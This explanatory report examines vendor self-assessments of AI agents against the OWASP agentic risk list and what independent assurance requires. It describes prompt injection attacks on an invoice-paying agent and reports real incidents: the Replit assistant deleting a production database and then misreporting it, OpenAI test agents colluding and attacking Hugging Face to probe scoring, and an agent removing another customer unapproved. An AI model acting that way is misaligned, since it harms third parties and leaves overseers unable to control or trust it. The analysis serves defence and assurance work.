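# Self-assessment of AI agents against published risk lists, and what independent assurance requires

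## AI agents, risk lists and the meaning of assurance

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal, with limited human supervision. An agent handling an invoice, for example, might open it, look up the supplier and schedule the payment, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question about it. Companies that sell agents, or software for governing them, often publish a compliance mapping, which is a table that matches the product's controls to the items in a public document and states how far the product covers each one. The document is usually a risk list, a published set of named ways in which a kind of system can fail or be attacked. For agents, it is usually the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Buyers tend to see the table summarised as "we cover all ten risks".

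Such a table is a self-assessment, since the company that fills it in also sells the product. Assurance requires justified confidence that a stated claim is true, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant can check. Outsiders currently often have little evidence to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. It found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents.

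### An agent that pays invoices

A manufacturing firm's accounts department might use an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices, email them when something is missing, and schedule payments through the firm's banking software. A vendor sells the agent, and a separate company, the model provider, runs the language model inside it. The manufacturer is the deployer, and decides which mailboxes, records and accounts the agent can reach.

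*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent similar to this invoice agent. In its hypothetical scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under the identity of a trusted agent. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Scheduling bank payments hardly seems to qualify, so a firm that buys the invoice agent anyway needs better evidence than most buyers do.

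### Why an agent is harder to vouch for than ordinary software

A conventional accounting program will nearly always process the same invoice the same way if its settings haven't changed, so a past test is good evidence of how it will behave later. Tests of AI agents are much weaker evidence. The six agencies point out that identical prompts can produce different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context keeps changing.

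In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, with deliberate randomness turned off where possible. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because both are predictable. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones.

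One of the two benchmarks simulates customer service, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The customer-service results rest on 26 tasks, and a language model did the judging. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but passed only 12 of them every time. A vendor who ran each test once might have recorded any of the 24 as a success.

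An agent's permissions affect its risk as much as the model does. An invoice agent that can only draft payments for a clerk to release is much less hazardous than the same product with direct access to the bank account. The deployer chooses between these setups, usually after the vendor has finished testing. Agents can also achieve a goal in a way that nobody intended. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real incident in which an agent, acting on its user's request, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

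Providers can also update a hosted model's weights, safety policies or serving systems without changing its address or version name, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe in *Test Before You Deploy*. They cite Anthropic's own account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. In their own small manual test, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the next day's result failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider but concede that ordinary randomness could also cause such a difference. A deployer usually cannot tell which was the cause.

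### Risk, control, criterion and evidence

Readers can easily assume that a compliance mapping contains things it doesn't. Four terms help to avoid this mistake, and one attack on the invoice agent illustrates all four.

A criminal sends an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's, with a line stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and that payment should go to the account below. The *risk* is that the agent takes this line as an instruction and pays the criminal. Security specialists call the technique prompt injection. Including it in a risk list is useful but does not prevent such payments.

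A *control* is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a risk. For example, the manufacturer might set up its payment system so that the agent cannot schedule a payment to a new bank account until a staff member has approved that account.

A *criterion* is the requirement against which an assessor judges the evidence, and it has to be precise enough that two competent assessors would reach the same verdict. "New bank accounts require human approval" is too vague because it leaves open whose approval counts, whether it must come before the payment, and where it is recorded. A usable version would be "For every payment that the agent scheduled in March to an account not previously used for that supplier, the payment system holds an approval that a named member of the accounts staff gave beforehand, covering that supplier and that account number." The international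 vocabulary for this field is looser. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines a "specified requirement" as a need or expectation that is stated, and allows it to be general. A document can therefore contain many specified requirements and still give an assessor no criterion.

*Evidence* is the information the assessor uses to reach the verdict. In this case, it is the bank's record of March payments and the payment system's record of approvals. A screenshot of the approval setting is also evidence, but Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration can show only what an agent could do, so establishing what it did requires the record of a run.

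Who wrote the record also matters. Zhao describes a teaching case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions held no approval. Under the firm's written policy, only an approval on that server counts, so this email contradicts the claim. If the server's log for that period had been lost, the verdict would have been "undecidable". Auditors similarly distinguish the sufficiency of evidence, which is its quantity, from its appropriateness, which is its quality, so a long log written by the agent itself may be sufficient but not appropriate.

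A table row with a risk on the left and a control on the right contains neither a criterion nor any evidence.

### Who assesses, and how much confidence follows

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. A first-party assessment is done by the person or organisation that provides the object, or by the organisation that is itself being assessed. A clear example is the invoice agent's vendor filling in its own mapping. The work still counts as first-party if an outside consultant does it on the vendor's behalf and under its control.

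A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as the manufacturer testing the agent before signing a contract. The standard's examples also include bodies that represent users, such as regulators that implement consumer-protection law. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and treat impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, as a separate property. An assessor can be independent without being impartial, for instance because it hopes to win next year's contract.

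In the UK, all these parties already do such work on AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it.

How much confidence an assessment supports is a separate question from who carried it out. The usual reference on levels of confidence is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. It distinguishes two levels of assurance by the remaining risk that the practitioner will give an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

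For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the agent's March payments met the approval rule. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the payments broke the rule. Readers can easily confuse the two conclusions, but a practitioner who does less work also tends to find fewer problems. The standard still expects limited assurance to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the English and Welsh accountants' institute, notes that even reasonable assurance never reduces the risk to zero.

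At both levels, a practitioner bound by professional rules on ethics and quality control gives a conclusion to users other than the party responsible for the subject matter. A vendor's own mapping provides neither level of assurance, however careful the vendor was.

A standards body writes requirements, but they bind a company only if a law or contract requires compliance or the company commits to them. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, describes the guidelines it will produce under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) as voluntary. A regulator enforces legal requirements and can act against a company that breaks them.

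### Five links between the claim and assurance

For "we cover all ten risks" to assure the manufacturer of anything, five things have to hold together.

1. The list is complete enough. If the attack that empties the account is not among the ten, covering all ten does not help.
2. The control addresses the risk. Encrypting stored invoices is good practice, but it does nothing to stop an agent from obeying a forged one.
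3. The control works. A clerk who approves every new bank account without phoning the supplier will let the forged invoice through.
4. The control is switched on in this deployment. The approval step may be an optional feature, or the accounts team may have disabled it during a busy quarter-end.
5. The control still works after changes to the model, the prompts, the tools or the permissions.

The vendor is well placed to give evidence that the control addresses the risk and that it works, at least in the vendor's own test environment. Only the manufacturer, or somebody with access to its systems, can show whether the control is on at the manufacturer's site. Whether the list is complete depends on who wrote it and on what new attacks people invent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing lists may miss some attacks unique to agents. They were referring to OWASP's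 older list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A list written for agents should do better, but it can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The link to later changes is the easiest to overlook. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release of a new model version is not a change event inside the deployer's organisation, so traditional change control does not catch it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the provider, model version, prompt templates or ranking of retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents themselves. That works for changes the deployer hears about. For the silent updates that Chishti and colleagues describe, only repeating the tests at regular intervals is likely to help.

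Because all five links must hold, moderate doubt about each adds up quickly. If a buyer is 90% sure of each link for a single risk and treats the links as independent, they should be about 59% sure that all five hold (0.9 to the fifth power). In practice the links are not independent and nobody has such precise numbers, but a buyer's confidence that all five hold cannot exceed their confidence in the weakest link.

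A narrower claim is easier to assure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends an assurance case, made up of claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. It finds that the argument is the weak part for agents, because their behaviour under test no longer matches their behaviour in the field in the way established methods assume. According to the paper, broad claims about a whole system remain unsubstantiated, but narrower ones can be supported if the test methods are mature and the remaining uncertainty is declared. For the invoice agent, a narrow claim might be that in March, at this firm, no payment went to a new bank account without prior approval. This omits most of what "all ten risks" seemed to cover, but an assessor with the right records could check whether it is true.

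## What a published risk list can and cannot be used for

A buyer who hears that a product covers all ten risks in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications should first find out what those risks are and how far the list can be relied on. The list is a good starting point for discussing an agent's security but a poor audit standard, and people at OWASP have warned for years against using its older web list as one.

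### Who wrote the list and who reviewed it

OWASP has published a Top 10 for web applications since 2003 and later added one for applications built on language models. Its Agentic Security Initiative, a working group that has published guidance since February 2025, wrote the Top 10 for agents. That list condenses the group's earlier, longer catalogue of threats and mitigations, along with several related guides.

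OWASP consulted widely for a list that no law required. In its press release of 10 December 2025, it credited more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers with over a year of work (OWASP, 2025). In their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, give higher figures of hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments on an early public draft. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides from January, Sotiropoulos (2026) names the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Financial Conduct Authority, NIST, Airbus, JPMorgan, Microsoft and the pest-control company Rentokil among the organisations consulted.

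An expert review board then evaluated the text. The launch post names eleven members: one from NIST, two from the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), two from Microsoft, one each from Cisco, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Zenity, which sells security for agents, as well as the security author Chris Hughes and Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI. OWASP's press release also mentions a representative of the European Commission. The post doesn't list any of the eleven as working for the Commission, but it describes Saucedo as an adviser to the EU, so the press release may mean him. Buyers should be careful with phrases like "reviewed by NIST". Apostol Vassilev, a NIST employee, reviewed the list and praised it warmly, but that does not make it a NIST standard.

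The leaders chose the items partly from evidence and partly by judgement. Sotiropoulos describes the method as real incidents and exploits "integrated with expert views". At least one name changed late. On a slide that Sotiropoulos marked "Release Candidate", ASI06 is "Memory & Context Injection", but in the final list it is "Memory & Context Poisoning". A vendor whose table has the older name may have worked from the draft, so readers may want to ask which version it used. OWASP's press release also used a different name for ASI01, "Agent Behavior Hijacking", which is "Agent Goal Hijack" in the final list.

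The December 2025 list, which has 2026 in its title, still seems to be the current edition. OWASP used it to classify each case in its summary of incidents from July to September 2026. However, OWASP announced a new edition of the companion list for language-model applications on 2 September 2026.

### The ten items, applied to one agent

The table applies each item to the manufacturer's invoice agent from the previous section. The middle column condenses Sotiropoulos's descriptions. The supplier payment example for ASI09 is his own, and the other examples adapt his scenarios or follow from his descriptions.

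| Item | What goes wrong | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces its goal | A line hidden in a PDF invoice tells the agent to email the firm's supplier list to a stranger, and it does |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | A crafted email convinces the agent that unpaid invoices are "old items", and it deletes them |
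| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority that it should not have inherited | The agent finds the finance director's login token left over from an earlier task and releases a payment that it may only draft |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component changes the agent's behaviour | An update to the add-on that reads PDFs swaps account numbers |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | The agent runs a "file converter" from a supplier's web page, and an intruder gains the server |
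| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory steers later work | A forged email leaves a note in the agent's memory that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent acts on it three weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | A fake purchasing agent confirms a delivery that never arrived, and the invoice agent pays for it |
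| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through linked agents | The agent misreads a currency, a forecasting agent then predicts a cash shortage, and a third agent stops all payments |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust the agent's output too much | The agent reports "bank details verified", and a clerk approves a fraudulent payment without phoning the supplier |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | The agent invents a clean-up task, deletes the payment history and reports that all is well |

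The items overlap a good deal. A forged invoice that changes a supplier's bank details could count as ASI01 when the agent follows its instructions, as ASI06 when the agent stores it for later, and as ASI09 when a clerk believes the agent's summary. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an account of OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security, notes that OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories. The article attributes this to the way language models receive their instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as one stream, in which they cannot reliably distinguish commands from data.

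Because risks on the list overlap, a vendor could enter one good filter against planted instructions in six rows of a mapping. A buyer should count those rows as one defence, because a failure of the filter would weaken the protection claimed in all six.

### What OWASP says its lists are for

On the list's download page, OWASP (2025) describes it as a "clear starting point" for reducing the risks of agents. Sotiropoulos calls it a compass in his slides, and he and his two co-authors called it a "north star" and a shared language in the launch post. These descriptions suggest that the list is meant for orientation. But the three also subtitled their post "The Benchmark for Agentic Security" and announced an Agentic Adoption Challenge that offers participating organisations "recognition, certification" and a showcase at an industry conference. The post gives no requirements for the certification,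 so a buyer who is shown such a certificate should ask what the vendor had to demonstrate to get it.

Companies have treated OWASP's web Top 10 as a standard for more than twenty years. An author of the 2007 edition told Pivot Point Security (2020), a security consultancy, that he had put a warning at the front: "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such." Companies ignored it. He blames the format because people see only ten things and conclude that those are all they need to do.

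By 2017, OWASP had partly accepted the Top 10's use as a standard. OWASP (2017) acknowledged that the list had become the de facto standard for application security, and said it had written the issues and recommendations "in a testable way" to help companies adopt it. It still referred organisations that needed a true standard to the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which contains requirements that a tester can verify.

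OWASP's advice for the 2021 edition, *How to use the OWASP Top 10 as a standard*, is stricter. It describes the list as primarily an awareness document, and as "the bare minimum" for anyone who wants to code or test against it. OWASP explains that the list documents risks, which are not necessarily easy to test. Most kinds of testing cannot detect insecure design, for example, which was one of the ten risks in 2021. Similarly, a scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs, but to find out whether anyone reads the logs and acts on them, an assessor has to interview staff and review how they handled past incidents.

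OWASP tells security tool vendors that ASVS is their only acceptable choice, because no tool can comprehensively detect or prevent all ten web risks. It discourages any claim of full coverage "because it's simply untrue".

OWASP wrote this about web applications, but the reasoning also applies to agents, probably with more force. The invoice agent's exposure to ASI09 depends on whether the manufacturer's clerks pick up the phone, and no vendor can build that into a product. ASI08 depends on which other agents the manufacturer has connected. A vendor who claims full coverage of these two items is therefore making a claim about the manufacturer's staff and systems.

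OWASP itself may see a need for something firmer than a risk list. It released an Agent Control Standard alongside its new language-model list in September 2026, based on the idea that outsiders should be able to inspect an agent, trace what it did and why, and control it. A vendor that maps its product to the Top 10 does not automatically meet this standard.

### The list as an audit criterion

Suppose the manufacturer hires an auditor to confirm that the invoice agent "covers the OWASP Top 10". Before collecting any evidence, the auditor has to decide whether the list can serve as the criterion. Under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard from the previous section, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

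The list does well on relevance, meaning that the resulting information helps the intended users decide. The manufacturer mainly wants to know whether a criminal can use the agent to steal its money, and several of the ten items bear directly on that. Each item's relevance depends on the deployment. A firm that runs a single agent can nearly ignore ASI07, while a firm that lets its agent remember suppliers' details should care about ASI06 more than most. A mapping with ten equal rows hides these differences, but that is more a problem with the table than with the list.

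The list is also easy to understand. A finance director with no technical background could read the ten names, hear one example for each, and take part in a sensible discussion of the invoice agent. The main source of confusion is the overlap between items. This matters little in conversation, but in an audit two people may file the same weakness under different items.

Neutrality is harder to judge. Under ISAE 3000, neutral criteria lead to information free from bias, and many people who shaped this list work for companies that sell agents or protection for them. Katz, who co-led the work, was a manager at the security company Tenable when the list came out. Several vendors used OWASP's press release to advertise. The security company Human, for instance, praised the list and then recommended its own product for governing agents. Sponsors pay to support the project, and when OWASP (2026)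 announced the new language-model list in September, it included their endorsements. One came from an executive at Palo Alto Networks, who had also praised the agentic list the previous December.

Commercial interest is not evidence of bias, though. If vendors had skewed the list towards what they can sell, we would expect it to favour risks that software can solve, but ASI09 and ASI10 are hard to address with a filter. The consultation also included banks, manufacturers and public bodies, which have an interest in hearing about every serious risk. The list is probably neutral, but readers can't see which proposals the contributors rejected.

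The list first falls short on completeness. Criteria are complete when the resulting information doesn't leave out factors that could reasonably affect the users' decisions. A list of ten risks leaves others out by design. Sotiropoulos's own slides show the risks of agents as a layer on top of those of generative AI, older machine learning and traditional computing, so an agent can do well on all ten items and still have the weaknesses of every layer beneath. For example, the invoice agent contains a language model, so it also faces the disclosure of sensitive information and the uncontrolled consumption of computing resources, both of which are on the 2025 list for language-model applications.

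Ordinary mistakes are a larger gap in the list for this buyer. An agent might pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent it twice, with no attacker, rogue behaviour or chain of other agents involved. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in their simulated customer service, which had no adversary. A manufacturer could easily lose more money to duplicate payments than to hijacked goals, but the ten items would give an auditor little reason to check for duplicate payments.

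OWASP's list fails most seriously on reliability. Under ISAE 3000, criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent conclusions. For that, an assessor needs to know what counts as a pass and how to check for it. OWASP's list describes risks, gives examples and recommends mitigations, but it does not provide either of these. In his slides, for example, Sotiropoulos recommends "strict tool scopes", monitoring for drift in the agent's behaviour, and regular attempts by testers to attack the system. These recommendations are sensible, but they do not specify how strict the scopes should be, how much drift should raise an alarm, or how often testers should attack the system.

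Because the list sets no pass threshold, two assessors can use it properly and reach opposite verdicts on the same test result. Suppose a tester plants false payment instructions in 200 invoices and the agent obeys three. One assessor considers the 1.5% failure rate acceptable and passes the product on ASI01. The other fails it because a criminal can send many invoices at almost no cost. If each attempt independently has a 1.5% chance of success, a criminal who sends 100 invoices has about a 78% chance of getting at least one payment (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰).

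The lack of a test method causes a similar problem earlier, when the tester chooses which instructions to try. The tester in this example might have copied all 200 from a public collection that the vendor had already trained its filter to recognise. A skilled attacker who spent a week studying the agent would probably have found something that worked far more often. The vendor could report either result under ASI01, and the manufacturer could not use the list to justify rejecting the easier test.

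Even a control of the recommended kind can help an attacker. Help Net Security describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2026 in Cursor, an AI coding tool. Cursor kept a list of harmless commands that the agent could run without asking, which seems to be the kind of constraint OWASP recommends. An attacker who tampered with the agent's surroundings could make those commands do something harmful, and Cursor would still approve them automatically. A vendor could truthfully have entered "allowlist of approved commands" as its control for ASI05 in a mapping to the OWASP list, and an auditor relying only on that list would have had no obvious reason to object.

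An auditor would therefore have to decline the engagement or agree with the manufacturer on extra criteria, with thresholds and test methods that OWASP did not supply. The audit's conclusion would then depend mostly on those additions, so a report that gives only the result "meets the OWASP Top 10" would leave out most of the basis for that result.

### The evidence behind the ten categories

A risk list can describe the dangers well even if it is unsuitable as an audit criterion. How well it describes them depends partly on whether people have seen each kind of failure happen.

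In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks", but they named a real case for only six. For ASI01, they cited EchoLeak, an attack in which a planted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data. They named no case for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. In Sotiropoulos's slides a month later, the examples for those four still read like invented scenarios, such as a low-privilege agent that accidentally inherits a powerful access token.

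According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition ties nearly every category to published vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports. The evidence has improved, though at least one category apparently still lacks a real case.

Most of this evidence, however, concerns coding agents. They make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks and, according to the article, account for most of the new attack data. The projects with the most security advisories are the workflow platform n8n, with 57, and the coding agent Claude Code, with 22. Advisory counts are hard to interpret, because a project that searches thoroughly for its flaws and discloses them will have more advisories than one that doesn't. For an agent that pays invoices, there is so far fairly little evidence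 about which of the ten risks is most likely to cause a loss.

OWASP's regular incident round-ups are a weak test of whether the list is missing anything, because of how OWASP compiles them. OWASP (2025) explained in an early round-up that it draws on online sources and direct reports, includes research findings alongside real attacks, and that the result is not exhaustive. The April to June 2026 round-up contains six selected cases, and OWASP aligned every entry in the July to September edition with its own lists. People who maintain a list are unlikely to discover that a category is missing if they select the incidents themselves and assign each one to a category already on the list. A fairer test is to take incidents that were in the news for other reasons and look for the item that would have warned of them.

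### Four recent incidents

The list covers poisoned components well. In March 2026 an attacker published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a software package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. Help Net Security reports that the backdoor was available for three hours, during which users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times. The attack matches the description of ASI04 almost exactly. The recommended mitigation would also have helped. A vendor that had set its software to use only a known version of LiteLLM, as Sotiropoulos advises, would not have installed a tampered version automatically. If the invoice agent used LiteLLM, a buyer working through the ten items would have had reason to ask the vendor about this risk.

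The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder case. Nisha (2026) reports in *The Month in Cyber* that OpenAI announced its own agents were responsible. The agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities in July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring worked.

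ASI10 is the best match because Sotiropoulos's description of rogue agents includes collusion, but it fits what happened better than why it happened. He attributes rogue behaviour to repeated injections, drift or compromised components, and an agent trying hard to do well in a test need not have been affected by any of these. A vendor that guarded against all three causes could still have had the same problem.

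ASI07 is also a poor match for the incident, even though the agents were sending each other messages. It covers messages that are forged, altered or replayed. The agents at OpenAI had a channel that should not have existed, and signing and encrypting every message on it would not have made Hugging Face any safer. An assessor who files the incident under ASI07 and then checks for message signing will be checking the wrong control.

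OWASP addresses people who build, defend or buy agents, and most of its advice concerns agents under their own control. In this incident, somebody else's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have covered all ten items for every agent it ran and still have suffered the attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate's waiting-list incident, in which an agent removed another customer, fits worse. Nobody had hijacked the agent's goal, and it had not gone rogue in any ordinary sense, because it was doing what its user wanted. ASI02 is the closest item, but Sotiropoulos describes tool misuse as the result of manipulated prompts or privileges, and this user had made an ordinary request. The equivalent for the manufacturer would be an agent that has to pay one supplier by Friday and cancels another supplier's payment to free up the cash.

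Some assessors would put this under ASI10 anyway, and OWASP's standard example of a rogue agent gives them a precedent. In 2025, a coding assistant at the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then gave false reports about it. There was no attacker in that case either. Help Net Security reports OWASP's argument that safety failures and security failures now belong with the same team, because an intruder could have used the same permissions that allowed the accident. The argument is convincing as advice on how to organise a company, but it also broadens ASI10 so much that the category could include almost any serious mistake by an agent, and a vendor's claim to cover it could then mean nearly anything.

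Other attacks fall outside the list altogether. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and develop ways to break in. They exposed roughly 150 GB of sensitive data, including tax data. OWASP covered the breach in an incident report, but it does not belong in a Top 10 for agentic applications because, based on the article, the AI was the attackers' tool and not a weak point in the agencies' own systems. The manufacturer should still expect attacks of this kind on its payment system, and a vendor's coverage of all ten rows does not protect against them.

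In these four cases, the list is strongest where an attacker reaches an agent through something it reads or installs. It is weaker where a capable agent goes too far pursuing a goal someone gave it. The sample is too small to show how common each kind of case is, but the second kind deserves attention from anyone who plans to let an agent move money, because filters against hostile text don't prevent it.

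### What the list is good for

The list is still useful to a buyer, most clearly because it provides a shared vocabulary. Before it existed, one vendor might have described a defence against "context manipulation" and another against "persistent injection", and the manufacturer would have had to work out whether they meant the same thing. Now it can ask both what they do about ASI06 and compare their answers more easily, though the shared name doesn't mean the answers are equally good. Other organisations have also adopted the terms. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists the items by their OWASP numbers on a page of its governance framework titled *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to the longer catalogue of threats or build it into products.

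The list also makes a first review quick. An accounts manager, someone from IT and an engineer from the vendor could go through the ten items in an afternoon, without a laboratory or an auditor. For each item, they would ask what it would look like at this firm, what would stop it, and how anyone would notice. Some of the answers will be "this can't happen here because we run only one agent", which is worth recording because it may stop being true.

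Such a review can lead to an immediate decision. Help Net Security describes two rules of thumb popular with people who build agents. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta", in which a single planted instruction can cause a leak because an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent work without human approval only if it has at most two of these three properties. The invoice agent reads the firm's payment records, opens emails from anyone and writes to suppliers. It has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs human approval. The manufacturer can work this out before seeing any of the vendor's evidence.

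A list also helps people think of risks outside their own experience. Accountants have long dealt with forged invoices and would think of ASI01 and ASI09 without help, at least once someone had explained that an agent can be fooled too. They are much less likely to think of false information that sits in an agent's memory for three weeks, or of a tampered software package. The 2007 web list's author compared it to advice on the places where "you're most likely to get mugged". Such advice helps visitors, provided they don't conclude that every other street is safe.

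In its guidance on the 2021 web list, OWASP recommends the list without reservation for raising awareness and as entry-level training material, and rates it the bare minimum for code review and penetration testing. Training on agents can include practice as well as reading. OWASP (2026) runs FinBot, a practice environment built around a simulated financial services application, in which people can attack and defend several cooperating agents with access to real tools. Staff at the manufacturer who spent a day with it would learn a good deal about what could go wrong with their own agent, but that would not be evidence that the agent is secure.

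The main argument against even these uses is that a ten-item list can seem to cover every risk. The manufacturer can reduce that danger by adding its own items before it sends the list to any vendor. For the invoice agent, it should probably add duplicate payments first, then payments that the agent makes or cancels at another supplier's expense.

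## Reading a vendor's compliance mapping line by line

Once the manufacturer has its own list of risks, it can read the tables that vendors send. Microsoft has published several compliance mappings for its Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that checks an agent's actions against a set of rules before the agent carries them out. These mappings are good practice material because the code is public and Microsoft rated the toolkit twice against the same ten OWASP risks, with different results.

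Imran Siddique, the toolkit's creator, announced it on 2 April 2026 in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* and described it as the first to address all ten risks. Four of its seven packages matter here. Agent OS intercepts an agent's actions and applies the customer's rules to them. AgentMesh gives agents identities and protects the messages between them. Agent Runtime restricts what an agent's code can do and can shut the agent down. Agent SRE limits the spread of failures, for instance by cutting off an agent that keeps making errors. The invoice agent's vendor, if it had built its product on this toolkit, might well send Microsoft's mapping to the manufacturer as evidence.

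### Ten out of ten, or seven

Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, last updated in March 2026, marks every risk in its table as "Covered". Below the table, Microsoft advises customers to combine the toolkit with other defences and refers them to a separate page on its limitations.

In April Microsoft added another mapping, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, which rates eight of its eleven risks "Full" and three "Partial". On the ten risks in both mappings, Microsoft scored ten out of ten in March and seven in April. The April summary also lists zero gaps, although Microsoft describes a "Known Gap" under each of the three partial ratings. Microsoft presumably means that every risk has at least one control, but someone who read only the summary would not guess that.

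Microsoft's April mapping, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, had no disclaimer in its header when first merged. By June it opened with one, apparently added later, in which Microsoft calls the mapping an internal self-assessment and not a third-party audit.

For a while, buyers could find either score. On 12 April, a few days after the new mapping appeared, Microsoft still advertised coverage of all ten risks on the front page of its code repository, *Agent Governance Toolkit*. The March mapping was still online in late April. By June, Microsoft's *Compliance*, an index of the toolkit's mappings, named the April mapping as the canonical page on the agentic risks. A manufacturer that had received the March table in the spring would have had to find this index to learn that Microsoft now endorsed a lower score.

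### The three ratings that differ

| Risk | March mapping | April mapping | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI04 Supply chain | Covered: an inventory of the agent's models, datasets and software packages | Partial: a list of permitted tools, but no software inventory and no scan for vulnerable packages | Judgement: the March evidence is a specification |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | Covered: access rules for the agent's memory, and a comparison of claims across several AI models | Partial: a tamper-evident log, but no protected memory store | Different components, perhaps also judgement |
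| ASI09 Misplaced trust | Covered: approval workflows, with several approvers for critical actions | Partial: a tamper-evident log, but no approval workflows | Different components |

For ASI09, the dates make it very unlikely that the toolkit itself changed between March and April. Siddique named approval workflows as the toolkit's control on 2 April. About a week later, Microsoft wrote in the April mapping that the toolkit had none built in. Microsoft's *OWASP ASI Policy Mapping*, last updated in May, again relied on approval workflows. For the toolkit to have changed, Microsoft would have had to remove the feature within days and restore it the next month.

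More probably, the two mappings describe different parts of the toolkit. The file Microsoft linked to for approvals in March belongs to an add-on for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The April evidence comes mostly from the code that filters messages and from an integration with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, so an approval feature in the MCP add-on could easily have been missed.

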